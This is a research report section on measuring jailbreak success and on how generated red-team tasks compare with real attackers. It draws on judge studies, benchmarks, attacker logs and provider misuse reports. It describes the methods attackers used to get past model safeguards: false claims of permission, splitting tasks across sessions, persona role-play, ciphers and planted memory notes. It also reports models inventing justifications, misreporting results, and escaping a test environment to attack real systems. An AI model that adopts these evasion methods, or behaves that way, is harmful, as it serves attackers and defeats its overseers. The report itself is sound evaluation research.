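*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%, where guessing would score 50%. However, people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already counted as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to recognise and make up most of the replies in an ordinary test. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies only to difficult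 cases, but a measured success rate depends on how those cases are judged.

The same study found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. Requiring several judges to agree, as Franco did, therefore gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

Repeated tries make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 harmless responses to the same request will include at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positives that people had confirmed. The paper suggests collecting several apparent successes for each request rather than stopping at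 the first.

### Test items that break no rule

A test made up of harmless requests is not a valid test of safety, even if the judge is perfect. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues resampled came from a set meant to contain only requests that violate the usage policies of major AI companies. In the original study, 31% to 52% of the requests in the set succeeded when asked plainly, depending on the model, and 80% to 94% did in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe, or they were right to answer many of the requests.

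The researchers compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly have been acceptable in two. The other seven were borderline. Several of the requests asked whether the model could do something forbidden instead of asking it to do it. The museum would make the same mistake if it tested its assistant with "Can you tell people when exhibitions open?" and counted "Yes, I can help with that" as a leak. The earlier study took its success rate of over 80% for political requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that OpenAI's ban was failing, but that rate can't support the conclusion.

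Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found other faults in the test sets of the time. In AdvBench, a popular set written by a language model, 24 of the 520 requests asked for the same kind of instructions. A question in another set asked whether "these symptoms" meant cancer without listing any. Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, contains 313 distinct requests that major companies prohibited and leading models refused, with answers that a person could check.

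Selecting requests this way makes success easier to interpret, but the results cover only requests that models already refuse. The list can also become outdated when policies change; OpenAI, for example, had recently lifted its ban on military uses. Treating harmless requests as forbidden also rewards over-refusal.

### Compliance without useful help

Suppose the museum's assistant, playing a retired curator, replies that the opening date is a secret and then talks about the wallpaper. A judge that looks only for refusals will record a success because the assistant didn't refuse, even though the visitor didn't learn the date.

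Many early jailbreak studies counted successes in this way. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. Their own judge also scores how specific and how convincing a response is, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

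StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of 0. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing also scores 0, even if the model was willing to help. To check these scores, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT overestimated the human ratings by 0.01 on average, while a search for refusal phrases overestimated them by 0.48.

The choice of judge still matters in 2026. When Nguyen and colleagues tested translation attacks on three small open models, they counted the attacks as successful on 96.0% of requests when they searched for refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when they used a judge that followed the StrongREJECT instructions. Translation ranked first of eight attacks by the first measure and last by the second. In 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

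However, their judges could not be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. For one of the other attacks, a trained classifier found no successes, while the StrongREJECT-style judge found them on 37.3% of requests. Without human labels, we can't tell which was more accurate. The StrongREJECT-style judge also used a different model from the one Souly and colleagues had checked, so its accuracy may differ.

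A specific and convincing answer may also be false. If the curator confidently invents an opening date, the reply could score highly on StrongREJECT without revealing the real one. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* deliberately counted incorrect help as harmful, since they wanted to know whether the model was trying to comply. That is reasonable to measure in safety training, but someone assessing the danger to the public also needs to know whether the help would work.

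### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Souly and colleagues suspected that many answers were poor because the jailbreaks made the models less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks in two ways. They added them to forbidden requests for a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were better at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. Researchers later called this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. It was somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who got past a capable model's safeguards would get a less capable model.

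Stronger models largely keep their capabilities when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. They used five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions, so they could count correct answers without relying on a judge's opinion. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the model to reason and answer, and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

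| Model | Average accuracy lost, in percentage points | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Of the five models, Opus 4.6 was the most capable and Haiku 4.5 the least. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking did better on every set of questions when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Across all five models, jailbreaking lowered performance more on the set that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that needed the least (12.0%).

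These averages are for loss of ability, which Zhu and colleagues measured separately from success in getting past safeguards. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the classifiers that now screen Anthropic's models. Nineteen of the 28 involve writing the text in a code, which makes the question itself harder to read, so the averages are weak evidence about role-play, disguise or decomposition in particular. The researchers also had to assume that the loss they measured on harmless questions would be similar on harmful ones, and they tested models from only one company.

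In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task and a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance substantially on longer tasks. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task. This advice seems right, particularly since the models released after Opus 4.6 are even more capable.

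### When one success is enough

A red-teamer could reply to all these objections that they never meant to measure anything. If the museum's assistant reveals the real opening date once, the fault exists, whatever the mix of framings or the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, calling such findings a kind of "existence proof", and direct their criticism at people who compare rates. Somebody still has to confirm that the date is correct and that the rules forbade revealing it, but then one conversation is enough for the museum to start on a repair.

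The museum needs to measure again to find out whether the repair worked. Suppose the assistant had leaked the date on 2% of runs of the original conversation. Ten clean runs after the repair would be weak evidence, because an unrepaired assistant would also produce ten clean runs 82% of the time. The museum would need 149 clean runs to bring that probability below 5%, and even these would test only one wording.

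Finding no successful attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If 1,000 independent conversations produce no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% upper limit), which would mean about 300 leaks in 100,000 similar conversations with visitors. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses this difference in scale by estimating how likely each test query is to draw the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grow in a regular way as the test set gets larger, which allowed the researchers to use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst cases among 100,000. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, so tasks unlike the requests the system will receive could give a misleading forecast.

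## How generated tasks compare with real attackers

To judge whether a test set resembles the requests attackers will send, evaluators need to know what attackers type, but few attackers publish this. The evidence comes from logs attackers left behind, AI companies that caught them, and large collections of ordinary conversations, and each source leaves out a different group of people.

### Who is in the evidence

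Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026 Cisco Talos described a collection of such logs from attackers' machines. The users include the operator of a network of hijacked televisions, a bulk emailer, people stealing passwords and cryptocurrency, and several people who may have been honest security testers.

AI developers can observe how attackers use their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one operation, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company cautions that these "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*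 (2026), by Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein, classifies the techniques used by 832 accounts that the company banned over a year.

Google publishes similar reports. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Google's investigations of break-ins, activity on its Gemini models and its research. A September edition followed, covering the misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools.

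Two academic studies cover many more conversations, most of them harmless. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combines six public collections totaling 2.2 million conversations. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 17,407 messages from conversations with chatbots that college educators built.

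| Evidence | How people get into it | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talos | They left prompt logs that Talos recovered | Careful attackers, and people who use only a chat website |
| Anthropic's case reports | Anthropic caught them and considered the case notable | Undetected attackers and routine offenders |
| Guru and colleagues | Anthropic banned them and knew enough about their techniques to classify them | Undetected attackers, and banned accounts with thin records |
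| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Google came across them on Gemini, after a break-in or in its research | Attackers whose use of AI left no trace |
| Creo and colleagues | Their chats are in a public collection | People with a reason to keep their chats private |
| Xiao and colleagues | They used one of the educators' chatbots | Most serious criminals |

Detection can distort the recorded mix of framings as well as the recorded number of attackers. Suppose 100 visitors try to get the museum's secret opening date in one month. Sixty make openly suspicious requests, and the museum's monitor flags half of them. The other forty politely give a false professional reason, and the monitor flags 5% of them. The museum will record 30 suspicious requests and two false reasons, so disguise will appear in about 6% of the recorded attempts, although 40% of all attempts used it. A generator trained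 on these records would produce far too few disguised tasks.

The Talos logs are especially useful because they don't depend on a provider's monitor. But they over-represent people careless enough to leave logs behind, so they are weaker evidence about the most skilled attackers.

### Mostly plain claims

Talos found that the attackers in the logs usually just told the model they were allowed to do what they were asking. It found no sophisticated encoding. The attackers often claimed to own the equipment. Some described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and some split risky work across several sessions and files. In this report's terms, the claims and labels are benign-context disguise, and the splitting is decomposition.

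Role-play was less prominent but did occur. One operator gave an AI agent a name and the persona of a criminal hacker. The model resisted when the operator tried to find weaknesses in an app, and the operator switched to a model without safety restrictions.

A log records what the attacker typed before the model complied, but it can't establish that the attacker's claim caused the model to comply, because the model might have answered the plain request too. The bulk emailer's log is better evidence than most, because the model first objected that people on the mailing lists had never signed up for the sender's service. When the emailer asserted that they were former users, the model dropped its objection and made up an explanation for the evidence that contradicted the claim.

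Similar claims failed in other logs. Some models asked for written authorisation, and one refused to change live systems whether or not the work was for a bug bounty. Another operator was refused in some sessions and got help in others after briefly claiming to own the target. Talos gives no success rate for any of these approaches. Its conclusion that safeguards offered little protection is therefore an impression drawn from cases that probably over-represent success, since people who gave up after a refusal would have left little for Talos to find.

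The espionage campaign of 2025 combined disguise with decomposition. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play, but it counts as disguise here because it is a false claim about the real world. The operators' software also split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these tasks to separate instances of Claude. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

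A generator that combines framings could have produced the outline of this approach. The museum visitor combines them in the same way when she claims to be a journalist and then asks about the season and the weekday separately. However, Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, which a set of separate test prompts doesn't reproduce.

People who attack models to test them have different habits. Giarrusso and colleagues found that the students in Rome used impersonation or fiction in 51% of their conversations. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested used ciphers. These jailbreaks came from outside testers who submitted them to Anthropic for rewards, from British and American government institutes, and from published research.

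Real attackers may be able to use ciphers but have had less need to. Many of the expert testers were attacking safeguards that already stopped simpler requests, whereas the attackers in the Talos logs often got what they wanted by claiming to have permission. If developers make such claims less effective, attackers will have a reason to try other methods. If they do, a test set copied from the 2026 logs would reflect past attacks better than current ones.

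### Ordinary users in large numbers

Creo and colleagues tested whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than other conversations. They used measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text. To compare two groups on each measure, they calculated Cliff's delta:

*δ* = *P*(*x* > *y*) − *P*(*x* < *y*)

Here *x* is a value drawn at random from one group and *y* a value from the other. The result is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 or −1 if the groups don't overlap. Across 36 comparisons, the average was 0.016, and the largest difference, in length, was only 0.20. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks written by ordinary people have a practical limit on their complexity, so developers may not face an endless arms race with these users.

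That conclusion depends heavily on how the study defines a jailbreak. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the assistant's messages as toxic, and as a failed one if only the user's messages are toxic. By this definition, a visitor who insults the museum's assistant and gets an insult back has jailbroken it, while one who politely obtains the secret date by posing as the press officer has had a normal conversation. Most of the disguised requests that Talos describes would probably count as normal too.

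The data also include two contests at DEF CON and a website where people shared their wildest chats. Most of the measures apply to single messages, so they would miss complexity in how someone splits a project across sessions. The finding is consistent with the plain language in the Talos logs, but it adds little evidence about disguise or decomposition.

Xiao and colleagues could directly compare builders' tests with later use. They followed 87 educators who took an online course and built 214 chatbots, of which 36 reached end users. For each of those 36, they listed the kinds of request users made and checked whether the builder had tried the same kind. The builders had tried 91% of the kinds of desired use but only six of the 23 kinds of adversarial use (26%), counted separately for each chatbot. Four of those six were simple probes of the chatbot's limits.

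"Adversarial" is meant mildly here, and covers asking for answers or having the chatbot ghostwrite an assignment as well as attempted jailbreaks. But the gap between builders and end users still affected how the chatbots performed. Handing over complete answers made up 38% of the failures with end users and only 4% of those in the builders' tests. In 92% of these end-user cases, the educators had already instructed the chatbot not to give direct answers, but they had seldom tried to make it break that rule in their tests.

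Chatbots did not fail less often when the educators who built them had tested them more, although a sample of 36 chatbots could be too small to show a modest benefit. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the educators had tested for the wrong users, since a teacher naturally imagines a cooperative student.

The 26% comes from tests the educators wrote themselves, so it isn't an estimate for generated task sets. Half of the educators held three trial conversations or fewer. A generator can produce more tests than that, but the same mistake can occur if its designers make up the list of framings. Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the categories from failures with earlier users. This would have helped the educators, but the categories would reflect any bias in which failures they had noticed.

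### What generated tasks leave out

Real attackers use all three framings, so generators are right to include them. Generated tasks differ from real attacks less in their wording than in the number of turns and the use of agents. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research red teaming, notes that most studies still use simplified, single-turn prompts. But 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues examined had misused Claude Code, an agent that can run commands and edit files. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also seen attackers move from basic prompting to agents.

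**Persistence after a refusal.** The operator of the hijacked televisions first claimed to be testing the defences of a home network. According to Talos, the model built the basic tools and began to resist only later, as the real purpose became clear. The operator kept arguing and the model kept resisting, but by then the operator had working software. A test that scored only the last reply would have recorded a refusal and missed the tools the model had already built.

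Many generated tasks end at the first refusal or start again from the beginning. Repeating the same prompt tests whether the target complies by chance more than whether it withstands a persistent attacker. If a museum's AI assistant refuses a request because the visitor has no press card, a real attacker can respond to that objection in the next message. Generators that write whole conversations imitate this better than fixed prompts do, provided that they react to the target's replies.

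Attackers can also take a refused request to another model or account. In one case in the September report, Anthropic found a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The developer had built the platform to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A test of Claude alone would record a refusal, but it couldn't show whether the scientist got the help elsewhere.

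The refusal may still have reduced what the scientist could achieve. In a separate case, safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited a researcher working on a dangerous virus to two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these mainly gave clerical help. The company has an interest in finding that its safeguards worked, but the example shows that it matters how capable an attacker's second-choice model is.

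Bans have a similar limit. The platform's operator regained access within days of losing it. In another case, a political hacker ran a month-long campaign using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity looked like the customers' own. Test prompts usually aren't tied to a particular user, so they can't be used to test whether a provider would recognise a returning attacker.

**Standing permissions.** A chat test normally begins with an empty conversation, but an agent may load notes and instructions from earlier sessions. One fraudster in the Talos logs had saved a claim that every target was approved in advance, and it applied to all later sessions. If the museum's assistant kept notes on regular visitors, a false note that one of them was on the staff could affect every later visit. Generators can test for this if the assistant being tested keeps memory between sessions.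 AutoRedClaw, for example, corrupts an assistant's lasting files.

Some real attacks are long projects. One operator's log contains 64 sessions in which the model issued more than 500 commands. Another attacker's two sessions contain more than 4,200 actions. Anthropic also describes an espionage group that saved its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so that each session could continue where the last had stopped. In work this long, a judge may not find any single reply to score as the attack. Benchmarks for misuse monitors use whole transcripts, so they resemble this kind of work more closely than sets of prompts do.

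Talos concludes that skill largely determines what an attacker can do with AI. Novices got malicious programs that worked, though not well, and couldn't improve them, while experts built far more capable systems. Guru and colleagues seem to disagree. They scored each banned account for risk and found that technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of its variation.

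The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Talos judged the quality of what people built, while the risk score combines intent, the model's potential contribution and the impact. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, which is an uncertain measure, and the sample excludes anyone skilled enough to avoid a ban. Either way, most task sets have no variable for skill, so the judge gives a reply the same score whether or not the reader could carry out the instructions.

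The text of a reply can be a poor guide to the harm done outside the chat. Anthropic found a commercial network that had published at least 8,913 slanted or invented news articles, most of which drew little visible response from real readers. Another user, who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers in breach of trade controls, made mundane-looking requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers. A judge that read only the replies would probably rate the news articles as the more serious misuse and might miss the purchases.

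A model's own account of an attack can be wrong. During the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. An evaluation that relied on those reports would have overstated the attackers' success.

### Contests and the price of a jailbreak

Human contests capture some of the adaptation that fixed prompts leave out, because contestants can read a refusal and try something else. The security company Gray Swan has run a public contest platform, the Arena, since September 2024. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), contestants in the first competition broke some models within minutes and could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. The company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition sponsored by Anthropic,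 Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

The new competition covers prompt injection against agents in simulated environments, not requests that users type themselves. The rules also require a person to direct each agent, which excludes the unattended operations Anthropic has described.

Unlike criminals, contestants compete for prizes, pursue goals the organisers chose and don't risk prison. They may therefore spend days on a well-defended model that a criminal would abandon for an easier one. They are also an unusual group. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical knowledge to set up than fooling a chatbot did.

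In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026), Timm and colleagues estimated what an attacker using their software would spend, on average, to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of techniques. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists for either model, finding it this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

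The researchers tested in stages to keep costs down. They tried each combination on eight goals in every domain and kept only the combinations that worked on at least half. They then tested the remaining combinations on 24 new goals and then on the full set of 72, where each had to succeed on at least 75%.

A price is easier to relate to a threat model than a success rate is, since attackers have limited money. It also helps to account for switching. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is the cost of breaking model *i*, an attacker who would be satisfied with any of *n* models faces a cost of

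min(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub>)

For the four models in the ranking, that is $58, however well the two strongest are defended. FAR.AI likewise says that security depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach. The formula assumes that every model would be equally useful once broken. FAR.AI did not test this, because its judges rated answers for relevance and specificity but not for correctness.

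The prices aren't a reliable guide to what an attacker would pay in practice, because they assume access to FAR.AI's software. The researchers recommend them only as a relative measure for anyone without it. The judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people had identified in a sample and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, so there may be more universal jailbreaks than the ranking shows. The tests covered models answering in a chat, not agents.

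The choice of goals is a more important difference from the attacks Talos describes. Half of FAR.AI's goals are plainly harmful as worded. For the other half, experts helped revise requests that a user could easily have passed off as benign. This makes the results easier to score but removes many of the ambiguous requests for which a false claim of permission is most useful.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak against Claude Opus 4.8, while Anthropic reports months of misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Both findings can be true because much of what the attackers wanted was programming, research or editing that honest users also request, and the attackers didn't need a prompt that worked on three-quarters of the most dangerous questions.

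### How much realism a test needs

Realism matters most when a red team wants to estimate risk. Suppose the museum wants to know how often its secret will leak next month. It needs to know how many visitors will try, which methods they will use and how often each method works. A set of generated tasks can estimate how often a method works if the set includes that method, but it can't show how many visitors will try or which methods they will use. If the tasks use framings in different proportions from real visitors, that would distort the total even if the rate for each framing were accurate.

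Realistic tasks also help a developer decide what to fix first. The museum could spend a month training its assistant to resist ciphers while visitors kept getting the date by posing as the press officer. Each fix may also make the assistant refuse honest visitors more often, so fixing a weakness that nobody exploits can do more harm than good.

But a task can expose a real fault without resembling a real attack. Timm and colleagues compared random combinations of techniques with ones an experienced red-teamer had chosen, and found that the two sets' success rates were closely correlated across ten pairings of model and domain (a rank correlation of 0.93). The expert's combinations succeeded more often, but mostly against the same weak points, even though many of the random ones were probably too odd for anyone to write by hand.

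*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. On scenarios from a 2025 contest in planting hidden instructions, the model had a higher average success rate than the human red-teamers. It also achieved all three of its goals in a test on real-world agents, without full knowledge of the models and software behind them. These results give no evidence that criminals would attack in the same way, but a developer can fix the weaknesses the model exposes before a criminal finds them by another route.

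Realistic tests can also be difficult to run safely. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes an executive at a red-teaming company who wants benchmarks to include longer attacks, measure their cost and use environments that resemble real networks. The article adds that models are getting better at trying to escape from such environments. Talos notes that the models behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were taking part in an authorised evaluation, with deliberately relaxed safeguards, when they escaped from their test environment and attacked real systems.

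Attackers' habits also change over time. In the second half of the year Guru and colleagues studied, 56% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, up from 33% in the first half. More of the attackers asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but a task set modelled on the first six months would have under-represented this work in the next six.

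Red teams also can't check a test set against attackers whom nobody has caught. Providers can report only the misuse they notice, and recovered logs come only from people who left them behind. A red team that used only documented methods would not test for any others. Generated tasks can at least include methods missing from the records, although a method's success in testing doesn't show whether anyone already uses it.
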